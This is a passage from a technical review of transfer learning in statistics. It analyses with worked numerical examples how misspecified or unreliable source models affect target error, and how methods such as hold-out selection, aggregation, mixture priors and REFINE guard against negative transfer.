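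Lin and Reimherr simulated three methods with 100 to 3,000 examples and true smoothness 2 or 3, and the error of each fell at close to the predicted rate. They plotted results for the best of many values of C, though they report that a wide range worked. The choice of C could matter in practice, because with C = 1, smoothness 1 and 1,000 examples, λ is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, far below the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic.

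The proof also needs an assumption about the eigenfunctions, the basic shapes into which the kernel splits functions. Roughly, their combined size must not be too large at any input, because noise near that input could then distort the fit too much. Earlier work often assumed that all eigenfunctions stay below a common bound, which holds for inputs spread evenly around a circle but may not hold elsewhere. Lin and Reimherr allow two weaker conditions. One limits a weighted sum of squared eigenfunctions at each input and is hard to check. The other lets the eigenfunctions grow with their index, at a rate that depends on d. With a single input variable, the permitted growth is zero, so this condition again requires a common bound. The simulations support the conclusion, but they used a single input variable on an interval, where it is unclear whether the assumption holds.

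The approach grew out of Smoothness Adaptive Transfer Learning, which Lin and Reimherr proposed in 2024. They had noticed that earlier offset methods used the same kernel and type of penalty for the source and the offset, even though these methods rely on the offset being simpler. Giving each its own Matérn kernel, which has adjustable smoothness, would require knowing both degrees of smoothness and would risk saturation if the guess was too low. Using a Gaussian kernel in both steps avoids having to choose a smoothness. The 2024 method used ridge regression for both steps, while the later one allows a different algorithm in each.

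This robustness applies only to the functions used for fitting, so subtracting a rough source from a smooth target is still a disadvantage.

### The best-fitting wrong coefficients

A straight line has a fixed number of coefficients, so no choice of penalty lets it follow a curve. With more data, least squares approaches the coefficients with the lowest expected error,

β* = the β that minimises E[(Y − ⟨β, X⟩)²].

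These are the true coefficients if the model is correct. Otherwise, they also depend on the input distribution, which therefore affects whether two tasks look similar.

Two tasks can look different even when the relation between input and output is the same. In the earlier example with y = x², the best line has slope 1 for inputs between 0 and 1, and slope 3 for inputs between 1 and 2. A learner comparing slopes would wrongly conclude that the relation had changed.

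Tasks can also look alike when their relations differ. Let the inputs be spread evenly between −1 and 1, with

- source: y = x + (x² − 1/3)
- target: y = x − (x² − 1/3).

The best line for both relations is y = x, yet the relations differ by 0.36 in mean square. This source is ideal for a learner restricted to straight lines, because its coefficients are exactly those of the learner's best line. The learner still has an excess risk of 0.089, with or without the source. If it switches to quadratics to remove that error and starts from a quadratic source model, the source's coefficient on x² is 1 when it should be −1. In any similarity test that compares coefficients, a close match therefore indicates that the source will help the particular model being fitted, but it is little evidence that the relations agree.

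### Omitted features

A linear model can also be wrong because it leaves out relevant features. Dar and colleagues analyse this case, assuming that the omitted features are independent of the included ones. The omitted features' contribution to the output then acts as extra noise in the target data. If the omitted features also influence the source coefficients, they act as an extra random difference between the tasks.

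Only the second effect enters the condition for transfer to beat ridge regression when both use their best penalties. With one source model, this is the same condition that Boharon and Dar reach, plus a term for the omitted features. Transfer wins when

δ² + aB + σ_S² d/(|d − n_S| − 1) < S,

where δ² is again the difference between the tasks, S now covers only the included target coefficients, B is the expected squared size of the omitted ones, and a measures how strongly the omitted features carry over into the source coefficients. The extra target noise does not appear. It makes both methods rely more on what they are pulled towards, so it can widen the gap between them but not reverse it.

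Omitting features can still turn a helpful source into a harmful one, because the signal in those features moves from S to B. Suppose δ² and the source noise term add up to 0.5. If the included features carry a signal of S = 1, transfer helps. But if 0.6 of that signal belongs to omitted features, S falls to 0.4 and transfer hurts, even with a = 0.

Adding features to the model reverses this process. In simulations by Dar and colleagues with 64 target examples, increasing the number of features from 64 to 192 cut the omitted share of the signal from 18 per cent to 3 per cent. Models with more coefficients than target examples could then have the lowest error, whereas they usually did worse when no relevant feature was missing. How far this result applies to real data depends on how quickly the omitted signal shrinks as features are added, a rate that Dar and colleagues assumed.

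The independence assumption matters too. Suppose y = x₁ + x₂ in both tasks, both features have variance 1, and the model omits x₂. If the correlation between the features is r, the best coefficient on x₁ is 1 + r, because x₁ partly predicts x₂. With r = 0.5 in the source and −0.5 in the target, the coefficients are 1.5 and 0.5. Omitting x₂ therefore creates a systematic difference between the coefficients even though the true relation is the same in both tasks, and averaging more sources with the same correlation would not remove it.

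### A misspecified source in a medical simulation

*Reluctant Transfer Learning in Penalized Regressions for Individualized Treatment Rules* (Oh and Qian, 2025) tested a misspecified source directly. An individualised treatment rule uses measurements such as age and laboratory results to choose each patient's treatment. Its value is the average outcome if patients in the target population follow it, so higher is better.

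Their method is offset transfer with an L1 penalty on changes to the source coefficients, so a coefficient changes only if the better fit to the target data outweighs the penalty. They compared it with Trans-Lasso and integrative transfer learning. Trans-Lasso fits the source and target data together, then corrects the result on the target data. Integrative transfer learning reweights patients to account for differences between populations, but assumes that a treatment has the same effect on patients with the same measurements in both populations.

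The simulation had 150 source patients, 30 target patients and 20 measurements. Treatment effects differed substantially between source and target. Oh and Qian made the source model wrong by adding 1.5 times the product of the first two measurements to the outcomes of treated source patients, a term that none of the fitted models contained. The averages over 100 runs were as follows.

| Method | Source model correct | Source model misspecified |
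|---|---|---|
| Integrative transfer learning | 4.51 | 4.09 |
| Trans-Lasso | 7.27 | 7.24 |
| Reluctant transfer learning | 7.35 | 7.31 |

The best possible rule had a value of 7.42, and learning from the target patients alone gave 6.83. Integrative transfer learning was 2.32 below target-only learning even when the source model was correctly specified, and misspecification widened the gap by another 0.42. Oh and Qian attribute the method's sensitivity to misspecification to its assumption of equal treatment effects, which was already badly violated. The other two methods can use target outcomes to correct the source coefficients, and both stayed well above target-only learning.

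The test was fairly easy for methods that can make such corrections. The measurements were Gaussian with mean zero, and the first two had a correlation of 0.3, so their product has an average of 0.3 and no linear relation to any measurement. The added term therefore changes only one of the best-fitting source coefficients, the average effect of treatment, which rises by 1.5 × 0.3 = 0.45. The rest of the term behaves like noise. The target outcomes did not contain this term, so the linear model was still correct for the target, and changing that one coefficient could undo the systematic part of the damage.

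When the target model is wrong as well, Oh and Qian's theory no longer promises the best rule. They bound the shortfall in value by a constant times

( E[(⟨β*, X⟩ − Q(X))²] + O(p/min(n, n_S)) )^((1+η)/(2+η)),

where X now includes the treatment, Q is the true average outcome, p is the number of coefficients, and η is larger when close calls between treatments are rarer. The first term is the error of the best linear model and does not shrink with more data. The second is of order p/n when there are fewer target than source patients, which is no better than the usual rate without a source, so the bound does not explain the gains in the simulation.

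The bound can also be too pessimistic about a wrong model, since a rule only has to pick the better treatment. If the true benefit of treatment is x³ and x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the best-fitting line is 0.6x. This line misjudges the size of the benefit almost everywhere, but its sign is always right, so it leads to the best decision for every patient.

Oh and Qian also used data from a trial of sleep apnoea treatments, where nobody knows the correct model. With 68 patients at the source site and 34 at the target site, they estimated a value of 2.40 for their method, 1.87 for target-only learning and 0.31 for integrative transfer learning. The 95 per cent interval for the advantage over target-only learning ran from 0.13 to 0.92. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single small target site.

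### Averaging models that are all wrong

A learner can average several models instead of relying on one. In *Sufficiency-Principled Transfer Learning via Model Averaging*, Zhang, Liu and Zhang (2025) rank the sources by how close their fitted coefficients are to the target's. They fit one linear model to the target data alone, another to the target data plus the nearest source, and so on until every source is in the pool. The final prediction is a weighted average of these models' predictions. The weights minimise the error on the target data plus a penalty that favours larger pools.

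Pooling data from different domains can also produce a best-fitting wrong coefficient. If two domains have slopes of 1 and 3, equal sample sizes and equally spread inputs, the pooled slope approaches 2, which is wrong for both. Zhang and colleagues call the average value of a pooled estimate its quasi-true parameter, and a pool's usefulness depends on how far this value is from the target's coefficients.

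They prove that when the target relation is not linear, the ratio of the loss with the chosen weights to the loss with the best possible weights approaches 1, whether the source models are right or wrong. Because all the weight can go on the target-only model, in the limit the average does no worse than target-only least squares at the target inputs in the sample.

This theorem requires the target model to be wrong by a large enough amount. Its average squared error under the best weights, the unavoidable error, must be large compared with √(p/n), where p is the number of coefficients and n is the number of examples. Choosing the weights from data can add an error of about √(p/n), and the ratio approaches 1 only if the unavoidable error is much larger than that. For the straight line, which has two coefficients and an unavoidable error of 0.089, the added error is up to 0.14 at 100 examples,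 more than the unavoidable error, and up to 0.014 at 10,000, ignoring constants. A separate bound by Zhang and colleagues does not require the model to be wrong, and limits the added error to about (M + 1)√(p/n), apart from logarithms, where M is the number of sources.

Averaging protects against a bad choice among the candidate models, but an average of straight lines is still a straight line, so the 0.089 remains no matter how the models are weighted.

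### What doubly robust methods protect against

Doubly robust methods use two models and need only one of them to be correct. Lin and Reimherr mention several that deal with covariate shift, including triply robust versions. A simple case has outputs for the source but only inputs for the target, and the learner wants to know the average target output. It fits an outcome model m(x) to the source data, and it estimates weights w(x) for how much more common each input is in the target than in the source. The estimate is

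average of m(X) over target inputs + average of w(X)(Y − m(X)) over source examples.

The second average is zero apart from noise if the outcome model is right, whatever the weights. If the weights are right, it corrects the outcome model's mistakes. In general the error is the source average of (w − w*)(μ − m), where w* and μ are the correct weights and outcomes, so it is zero if either factor is zero.

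For example, suppose the input x is 0 or 1 and the output equals x. Half of the source inputs and 80 per cent of the target inputs are 1, so the true average output on the target is 0.8. The wrong outcome model predicts 0.5 everywhere, and the wrong weights are all 1.

| Outcome model | Weights | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 0.8 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.5 |

In the second row, the average is right, but the outcome model still predicts 0.5 for everyone, so double robustness for an average does not produce good individual predictions.

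It also does not protect against concept shift. If every target output were higher by 1, the true average would be 1.8, but the estimates in the table would stay the same because the method never uses a target output. Integrative transfer learning also combines weights with an outcome model, and it assumes that treatment effects carry over from source to target. When they did not, it performed far worse than target-only learning, even with a correctly specified source.

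## How can a learner decide to ignore the source model?

Only labelled target examples can reveal a concept shift, so a learner must check the source model against them to guard against one. It can then drop a poor source or give it less weight, but the check uses up labels, which are scarce.

### Choosing on held-out data

The simplest procedure has four steps.

1. Split the labelled target examples into a training part and a validation part.
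2. Fit a target-only predictor and one or more transferred predictors on the training part.
3. Measure the error of every predictor on the validation part.
4. Keep the predictor with the lowest error.

*Context-Constrained Transfer Learning for Tabular Foundation Models via Data Distillation* (Lin and Li, 2026) applies this to networks that take labelled rows of a table as input and predict the missing labels of other rows without retraining. The method selects source rows that are close to the test inputs and roughly agree with a target-only prediction, then performs offset transfer. It repeats this for 40 combinations of settings and adds the target-only predictor as a 41st candidate.

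Suppose there are K candidates, no squared error exceeds B, and the validation part has n_v examples. Lin and Li prove that, with probability at least 1 − q, the target error R of the selected predictor satisfies

R(selected) ≤ lowest R among the candidates + 2B √( log(2K/q) / (2n_v) ).

B times the square root limits how much any candidate's validation error can differ from its true error. The factor of 2 accounts for two such differences, since the selected candidate's validation error may be lower than its true error while the best candidate's is higher.

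For a classifier that outputs 0 or 1, the squared error is the error rate and B is 1. With 11 candidates, 95 per cent confidence and 200 validation examples, the extra term is about 0.25. If target-only learning misclassifies 20 per cent of cases, the guaranteed upper bound on the selected predictor's error rate is 45 per cent, only slightly better than random guessing. With 20,000 validation examples the term falls to 0.025, but a learner with that many labels has much less need of a source model. Cutting the list to two candidates with 200 examples only reduces the term to 0.21.

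The guarantee is even weaker in Lin and Li's simulations, which used 75 validation examples and a noise variance of 1. These values make the extra term 0.44B. The largest of 75 squared errors would typically be around 10, so the term is above 4, while target-only learning had an excess risk of only 0.98 in one of these simulations.

In practice, hold-out selection works much better than this because it tests every candidate on the same validation examples, so much of the noise cancels when their errors are compared. If two predictors differ by 0.5 in root mean square, noise of variance 1 adds only about 0.12 to the standard error of the difference between their validation errors. Closer predictors are harder to rank, but choosing the worse one also increases the error less.

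The simulation with the excess risk of 0.98 had 150 target rows and 20,000 source rows, half of them from a population quite unlike the target. Lin and Li's method reduced the excess risk to 0.56. A simpler method that always transferred from randomly drawn source rows did substantially worse than target-only learning. Because the simpler method had no target-only candidate to fall back on, the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of choosing rows carefully from that of the hold-out choice.

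The theorem's baseline is also weaker than the phrase "no negative transfer" suggests. The target-only candidate trains on only half of the target examples, and halving the examples doubles the error when estimating a mean. Lin and Li refit the selected candidate on all 150 examples, which lowered its error in all their main regression simulations, but the theorem doesn't cover the refitted predictor.

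### Averaging the candidates

A learner can also average the candidates, as Zhang and colleagues do, which statisticians call aggregation. The best-known example in transfer learning is Trans-Lasso, which Sai Li, Tony Cai and Hongzhe Li proposed in 2022. Wycoff, Arab and Singh (2026), in *Formal Bayesian Transfer Learning via the Total Risk Prior*, summarise its core as offset transfer with two Lasso regressions, one on the pooled sources and one for the correction. Trans-Lasso uses aggregation because the learner doesn't know which sources belong in the pool.

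Lin and Reimherr adapt the idea to functional linear models, in which each input is a whole curve.

1. Split the target data in half and fit a target-only model to the first half.
2. Fit a model to each of the T sources and rank the sources by their distance from the target-only model.
3. For each t from 1 to T, pool the t nearest sources and use the first half of the target data to learn a correction.
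4. Use the second half to choose weights for the resulting T + 1 candidates.

The excess risk of the average is at most that of the best candidate plus a term of order log T × log n/n, where n is the number of target examples. As n grows from 150 to 15,000, this term shrinks by a factor of 52, compared with a factor of 10 for the extra term for hold-out selection.

Averaging has this advantage because squared error is curved. If two predictors err by a and b at some input, the squared error of their average is

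((a + b)/2)² = (a² + b²)/2 − (a − b)²/4.

When the data cannot show which of two predictors is better, averaging them beats picking one at random, and the benefit is largest when their predictions differ most.

Lin and Reimherr argue that the aggregation cost is usually negligible next to the transfer error. This is eventually true, but it can require a lot of data. With 20 sources and a target-only rate of n^(−2/3), the formula for the aggregation cost exceeds the target-only rate until n reaches about 30,000, ignoring constants. The actual constants must be more favorable, because aggregation still did better than target-only learning in their simulations with 150 target examples and 20 sources.

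To match a learner that knows which sources are good, the method needs a clear gap between good and bad sources, so that the ranking puts all the good ones first. The fallback doesn't depend on this gap. Even if the ranking is useless, the target-only model is still among the candidates, and the average can be worse than it only by the aggregation cost. (As with hold-out selection, this is a target-only model fitted to half the data.)

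Lin and Reimherr weight the sources with a sparse scheme that sets most weights to exactly zero, which removes bad sources completely. Exponential weights, a common alternative, stay positive for every candidate, and in the simulations they did worse than sparse weights, especially when few of the sources were good. Excluding sources also risks missing helpful ones, an objection Wycoff and colleagues raise against the aggregation in Trans-Lasso, though they say it does protect against harmful sources.

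### Using the source only near the boundary

The procedures so far make one decision for all inputs, but in classification a learner can decide separately for each input. Let η(x) be the probability that a target case with input x has label 1. The best classifier predicts 1 when η(x) is at least ½. *Robust Transfer Learning with Unreliable Source Data* (Fan, Gao and Klusowski, 2023) proposes Transfer Around Boundary, a method that uses an estimate η̂ of η from the target data, a classifier from the source and a threshold τ.

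- If |η̂(x) − ½| ≥ τ, predict from η̂(x).
- Otherwise, predict whatever the source classifier predicts.

Suppose that η̂ is always within τ of η. When η̂(x) is at least τ away from ½, it is on the correct side of ½, so the target prediction is the best possible one. When η̂(x) is closer than that, η(x) is within 2τ of ½, so the two labels are almost equally likely. The learner uses the source only in this second case, where choosing the wrong label raises the error rate at x by 2|η(x) − ½|, which is less than 4τ.

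For example, suppose η is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the target population. A source classifier that is always wrong has an excess error rate of 0.5. The method limits the excess error from this classifier to 0.08 when τ = 0.1 and to 0.02 when τ = 0.05.

Fan and colleagues measure how unreliable a source is by its ambiguity level. Let η_S be the source's version of η. The source's signal s(x) is |η_S(x) − ½| if η_S and η are on the same side of ½, and zero otherwise. The ambiguity level ε(z) is an upper bound on

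E[ |η(X) − ½| × 1{ s(X) ≤ C|η(X) − ½|^γ and |η(X) − ½| ≤ z } ],

where 1{·} is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and C and γ set how strong a signal the source has to give. The expression adds up what is at stake at inputs near the boundary where the source's signal is weak or wrong.

A source can be badly wrong and still have no ambiguity at the inputs where the learner would use it. If its labels are reversed wherever η exceeds 0.9 and agree with the target elsewhere, ε(0.2) is zero, and a learner with τ = 0.1 never uses the source where it is wrong. If the labels are instead reversed where η is between 0.5 and 0.6, the learner may use the wrong labels, but this adds only 0.01 to the error rate in the evenly spread example.

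The main theorem bounds the expected excess error rate by a constant times

min( source risk + ε(2τ), τ^(1+α) ) + a small failure probability.

Here the source risk is the risk from the source classifier's mistakes at inputs where the source's signal is strong. The exponent α is larger when fewer inputs lie close to the boundary. The second part of the minimum holds however bad the source is, so it is the fallback. With a suitable τ, this part matches the usual target-only rate up to logarithmic factors.

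For logistic regression, only the angle between the source and target coefficients matters. A source whose coefficients are all twice the target's classifies every input correctly, but it is useless to a method that heavily penalises the difference between coefficients. If 5 of 200 features matter and there are 200 target examples, the theory suggests, ignoring constants, that a large source sample helps when the angle is below roughly 21 degrees.

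The method's weak point is its threshold. Fan and colleagues suggest a value between 0.5/√n and 1/√n, which is 0.05 to 0.1 for 100 target examples. Their theorem requires a threshold of at least the order of the estimation error of η̂ times the logarithm of the larger sample size. With an estimation error of 0.1 and 10,000 source examples, that is 0.92 if the unstated constant is 1, and with any threshold above ½ the learner always follows the source. The guarantee therefore applies to large samples, although simulations with nearest-neighbour and logistic classifiers support the method. The guarantee also requires η̂ to approach its true value. A misspecified target model can make wrong predictions with high confidence, and the learner would then ignore a source that was right.

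### Testing for similarity first

Another approach is to test whether the tasks are similar before transferring anything. Comparing coefficients is not enough for this, as the earlier examples with straight lines showed. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Two-Sample Testing for Regression Discrepancy and Model Misspecification in High Dimensions*, therefore test similarity and model fit together. Their null hypothesis has three parts:

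- the target model is correctly specified
- the source model is correctly specified
- the mean squared difference d between the two fitted relations is above zero but no larger than a tolerance Δ.

The similarity part starts from the statistic √n_total (d̂ − Δ)/σ̂, where d̂ estimates d, n_total counts the examples from both tasks and σ̂ scales the statistic to have a standard deviation of about 1. If d is well below Δ, this statistic is very negative and the test almost never rejects, which Peng and colleagues regard as too conservative. They replace a very negative statistic with a scaled difference between two estimates of d from separate halves of the data, which brings the rejection rate back to about 5 per cent. They then add a statistic for each model's fit, but only if it is large enough to indicate misspecification.

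In one simulation, both models were correct and d was 1.25. With 200 target examples, 500 source examples and 50 features, the similarity tests rejected in the following shares of 1,000 runs.

| Tolerance Δ | Is d within the tolerance? | Adaptive test | Ordinary test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | yes | 4.4% | 0.0% |
| 1.5 | yes | 2.2% | 0.1% |
| 1.1 | no | 20.7% | 20.7% |
| 1.0 | no | 39.5% | 39.5% |
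| 0.8 | no | 82.5% | 82.5% |

The adaptive version does not seem worth using to decide whether to transfer, because it rejects some sources that are well within the tolerance and detects almost no additional bad ones.

The table also shows why a failure to reject is not evidence of similarity. At a tolerance of 1.0, the tasks differ by more than the tolerance, yet the test fails to reject in about 60 per cent of runs. It would fail more often with fewer target examples, so a learner that transfers whenever the test fails to reject would transfer most often when it has the least target data. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that a failure to reject does not mean that transfer will help. They defend their choice of null hypothesis by pointing out that starting from a pretrained model is now normal practice, so the useful question is whether there is enough evidence to stop.

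A cautious learner can reverse the hypotheses by assuming that d is at least Δ and transferring only if the test rejects this assumption. Suppose Δ is 1 and the estimate of d is 0.9 with a standard error of 0.5. The estimate is 0.2 standard errors below the tolerance, so neither test rejects at the 5 per cent level. The learner would transfer under the original test and refuse under the reversed one, on the same data. Which test is better depends on whether harmful transfer or missing out on helpful transfer would be worse.

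Rejecting the joint hypothesis doesn't show that the source is harmful either. In the earlier example, two different curves had the same best-fitting line, so the source was ideal for a learner restricted to straight lines. With enough data, the test would still correctly reject the joint hypothesis, because neither relation is linear.

No fixed tolerance is right at every sample size. In the earlier pooling example, with 1,000 source examples and a noise variance of 1, pooling helped with 10 target examples as long as the squared difference between the coefficients was below 0.101. With 100 target examples, the squared difference had to be below 0.011.

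### Estimating the gain from transfer

Cherkaoui and colleagues need no tolerance because they estimate the gain directly, as the target-only error minus the error after pooling. Their learner adds source data in small chunks. At each step it estimates the gain from adding a chunk from each source, adds the chunk with the highest estimate, and stops when no estimate is above zero. This requires the source data, so someone who has only downloaded a model cannot use it.

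The one-coefficient example shows how the estimate works. With n target examples, N source examples and noise variance σ², write v = σ²(1/n + 1/N) and w = N/(n + N). If the coefficients differ by δ, the true gain is

w²(v − δ²).

The learner doesn't know δ, but it can compare the source estimate b̂_S with the target estimate b̂_T. Their squared difference exceeds δ² by v on average because of noise. Correcting for this gives the estimated gain

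w²(2v − (b̂_S − b̂_T)²).

This is positive when the two estimates are less than √2 standard errors apart.

An estimated gain can be positive by chance, so Cherkaoui and colleagues compute a lower bound on the true gain by subtracting √((1 − q)/q) standard deviations from the estimate. They accept the source data only if this bound is positive, which limits the chance of accepting harmful data to at most q. (The paper prints the inequality for this bound in the wrong direction.)

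This test is very strict. For q = 0.05, it subtracts 4.36 standard deviations from the estimated gain. In the one-coefficient example, the estimated gain is never more than 2w²v and its standard deviation is at least √2 w²v, so the test rejects the source even if the two estimates are identical. More coefficients provide more evidence. With 50 coefficients, inputs spread equally in all directions and a known standard deviation, the test would accept a source with exactly the target's coefficients in about three samples out of four.

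Cherkaoui and colleagues therefore use a looser rule in their experiments and subtract only 0.01 standard deviations. This corresponds to q = 0.9999 in the strict test's formula, which guarantees practically nothing. With one coefficient, the looser rule accepts a source identical to the target in 84 per cent of samples and a source with δ² = 4v in 28 per cent. Pooling the latter source roughly quadruples the error when source examples are plentiful.

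The experiments are still encouraging. In simulations with 50 coefficients and 100 to 10,000 target examples, the method's average error never exceeded that of target-only learning. It borrowed nothing when the tasks differed too much or the source noise was too high. On two real datasets, one about emails and one about Boston housing, this method and most of the others compared did about as well as target-only learning. Cherkaoui and colleagues conclude that when the linear model is misspecified, the main benefit is preventing large losses.

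The method sets aside about 50 target examples for validation. For regression, it estimates the gain using only the inputs of these examples, so unlabelled examples should be enough for this step. That would help when labels are scarce.

### Mixture priors

A Bayesian learner can build the possibility of a bad source into its prior. Suppose it wants to estimate the difference between a target mean and the source model's estimate of it. It gives a probability of 0.8 to the source being nearly right, in which case the difference has the prior N(0, 0.1²), and 0.2 to the source being uninformative, in which case the prior is N(0, 10²). The observed target mean has a standard error of 0.2.

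If the source is nearly right, the observed mean has variance 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05. If it is uninformative, the variance is 10² + 0.2² = 100.04. Writing φ(x; V) for the normal density with mean zero and variance V, an observed mean of x leaves the source with the weight

0.8 φ(x; 0.05) / ( 0.8 φ(x; 0.05) + 0.2 φ(x; 100.04) ).

The source prior alone would shrink every observation to a fifth of its size, and the vague prior would leave it almost unchanged. The mixture averages these two estimates using the weight.

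| Observed mean | Weight on the source | Mixture estimate | Estimate with the source prior alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.20 |

The last column shows regularised transfer with a squared penalty. Unlike that penalty, the mixture stops pulling the learner toward the source estimate when the disagreement is large. It needs only the source estimate and no held-out set, so it would work with a downloaded model.

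The mixture protects best against sources that are very wrong. An observed mean of 0.5 is 2.5 standard errors from the source, but the source still keeps a weight of 0.94 and pulls the estimate down to 0.13. If the true mean is 0.5, the squared error is about 0.14, whereas the observed mean alone has an expected squared error of 0.04.

A learner that widens its vague prior to be more neutral ends up relying more on the source, because the wider prior spreads its probability over more values and leaves less for the one the learner observes. If the prior's standard deviation were 1,000 instead of 10, an observed mean of 1.0 would leave the source with a weight of 0.45 instead of 0.01, even though the observation is five standard errors from the source's prediction.

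Wycoff and colleagues extend the idea to several sources and many coefficients. Each source k has an indicator η_k, which is 1 if the source takes part in the transfer and 0 if it doesn't. Given the source coefficients β_k, their Total Risk Prior centres the target coefficients on

(Σ η_k X_kᵀX_k + τI)⁻¹ Σ η_k X_kᵀX_k β_k,

where X_k holds the inputs of source k and τ here is a small ridge penalty. With τ = 0, these are the coefficients that would predict best across all the included sources together. The learner then estimates the source coefficients, the target coefficients and the indicators jointly, and averages over the possible sets of sources. Methods that fit the sources first and fix the result can't go back and remove a source that turns out to be harmful.

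If the learner excludes every source, the prior centres on zero, so the fallback is to shrink the coefficients towards zero. For a single source and P coefficients, with even prior odds, large samples and a large gap between the tasks, the odds in favour of including the source are approximately

( ‖β_T‖₁ / ‖β_T − β_S‖₁ )^(P+1),

where β_T and β_S are the target and source coefficients. The learner therefore favours a source that is closer to the target than zero is, much like the condition that Dar and colleagues found for tuned penalties. A source at half the distance gets odds of 4 to 1 with one coefficient and 2,048 to 1 with ten, so with many coefficients the choice becomes nearly all or nothing.

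Wycoff and colleagues also prove that if exactly one set of sources reproduces the target coefficients, that set's probability approaches 1 as all the datasets grow, provided the prior allows for very strong penalties. An exact match is unlikely in practice. Without one, the indicators can remain uncertain even in large samples, but the estimated target coefficients still approach their true values.

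One test of the Total Risk Prior used gene expression data from 37 human tissues to predict the activity of one gene from that of 399 others. In each run, one tissue was the target and 4, 8, 16 or 32 of the rest were sources. The Total Risk Prior had a lower median error than the other methods, including Trans-Lasso, especially with few sources. With 32 sources, its upper-quartile error was also lower, so its worst runs tended to have smaller errors. With few sources, Trans-Lasso had a higher upper-quartile error than ordinary least squares on all the data pooled together.

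These tissues are not a hard test of whether the method can ignore a source. The target-only Lasso's upper-quartile error was too high to fit on the plot, which suggests that most of the sources were useful. The method is also slow for a linear model, since a single fit with 36 sources takes about five hours on a graphics processor. Like adaptive source selection, it needs the source data.

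## Can a network be built so that a bad source does not hold it back?

Hold-out selection and averaging need at least two finished predictors, one that uses the source and one that does not. A single network can also include a fallback, if part of it can learn the target task without the source. *REFINE* (Xu, Nakada and colleagues, 2025), short for Residual Feature Integration, proposes such a network and proves that a bad source does not worsen its rate of learning.

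### Two routes from input to prediction

A deep network turns its input into a list of numbers, called features, and its last layer combines them into a prediction. REFINE takes four steps.

1. It freezes a pretrained network and takes the features z(x) from just before the last layer.
2. It adds a second and usually smaller network h, the encoder, which receives the raw input x.
3. It joins both sets of features and feeds them to a new output layer.
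4. It trains the encoder and the output layer together on the target data.

In the version that Xu and colleagues analyse, the prediction is

g(x) = ⟨v, z(x)⟩ + u·h(x),

where v holds one weight for each of the p source features and u is a single number. Setting v to zero gives an ordinary network trained from scratch, and setting u to zero gives a linear probe.

REFINE can therefore give the source features no weight, whereas offset transfer always adds the source prediction at full strength.

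The encoder's access to the raw input also matters. An adapter, which is a small network trained on top of frozen features, gives two inputs the same output if the pretrained network gives them the same features. In a test on product reviews, Xu and colleagues made an adapter up to 500 times larger, and its accuracy stayed between 65 and 66 per cent. A network trained from scratch scored 68.5 per cent, and REFINE scored 70.3 per cent.

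The formula is a special case of the affine class that Minami and colleagues derived, in which a constant multiplies the function of the raw input. Xu and colleagues say that earlier work only rescales and shifts the source model's output, but the class also includes this function. The jointly fitted sum in Minami and colleagues' robot-arm experiment was already close to REFINE, and it nearly matched target-only learning at the joint where two-step offset transfer did badly.

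### The bound, term by term

The theorem covers regression with squared loss, n target examples and d inputs. Let v* be the weights that bring ⟨v, z(x)⟩ closest to the true function f*. What remains, f* − ⟨v*, z⟩, is the residual that the encoder has to learn. Suppose it has smoothness m, and let ρ* be its size, counting its derivatives as well as its values. The learner chooses a number ρ as its guess at ρ* and gives the encoder about (nρ²)^(d/(2m+d)) weights. If g minimises the training error exactly, its expected excess risk is at most a constant times

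ρ^(2d/(2m+d)) n^(−2m/(2m+d)) log n + ρ*² ρ^(−4m/(2m+d)) n^(−2m/(2m+d)) + p log n/n.

The first term is the error from fitting noise with the encoder. Apart from the logarithm, it is the number of encoder weights divided by n. The second is the error from approximating the residual with an encoder of limited size. It grows with the residual and shrinks as the encoder gets larger. The third is the error from estimating the p weights on the source features, which is present whether or not those features are useful.

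Two corollaries follow, leaving out logarithms. For any fixed ρ, the excess risk is of order

n^(−2m/(2m+d)) + p/n,

which is the usual target-only rate plus the cost of the source weights. If the learner sets ρ equal to ρ*, this improves to

ρ*^(2d/(2m+d)) n^(−2m/(2m+d)) + p/n.

When the source features explain the target function completely, ρ* is zero and only p/n remains, as in linear regression with p coefficients.

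### What "no worse rate" permits

Suppose the smoothness is 1.5 and there are 3 inputs, 10,000 target examples and 50 source features. Without constants and logarithms, the errors are as follows.

| Method | Encoder error | Cost of source weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 0.010 | none | 0.010 |
| REFINE, useless source (ρ* = 1) | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| REFINE, good source (ρ* = 0.1) | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.006 |

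The encoder has about 100 weights in the first two rows and 10 in the third. A good source therefore helps by letting the learner use a smaller encoder.

The useless source raises the error by half, which is negative transfer by the definition used so far. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the error added by the source weights shrinks faster than the rest of the error as the number of examples grows. It adds 100 per cent to the target-only error at 2,500 examples, 50 per cent at 10,000 and 5 per cent at a million. But with 500 source features instead of 50, REFINE's error at 10,000 examples would be 0.051 with the good source and 0.060 with the useless one, against 0.010 from scratch, so even the good source would raise the error. *Residual Feature Integration is Sufficient to Prevent Negative Transfer*, a conference talk by the same researchers, claims more precisely to avoid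 negative transfer "in rate".

Real pretrained networks are far from the worked case. In the main image experiments, the source network has 2,560 features and the learner has 4,000 labelled target images, so p/n alone is 0.64. Each image has 3,072 input values, so with smoothness 1.5 the target-only rate is n^(−0.001), which is still 0.99 at 4,000 examples. The theorem gives a reason to expect the design to work, but it can't be used to predict how well it will work on photographs.

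### How far the guarantee reaches

To gain from a good source, the learner needs to know how good it is. In the worked case, suppose the learner sizes the encoder for a useless source (ρ = 1) but the source is good (ρ* = 0.1). Counting only the larger of the two encoder terms, the bound is 0.015, so the learner is safe but gets none of the benefit. If it sizes the encoder for a good source and the source is useless, ten weights have to reproduce the whole target function, and the bound is 0.105, about ten times the error of learning from scratch. The fallback corollary still holds for ρ = 0.1, because a fixed factor of ten does not change the rate. A learner could choose the encoder's size on held-out data, but the theorem doesn't cover that step.

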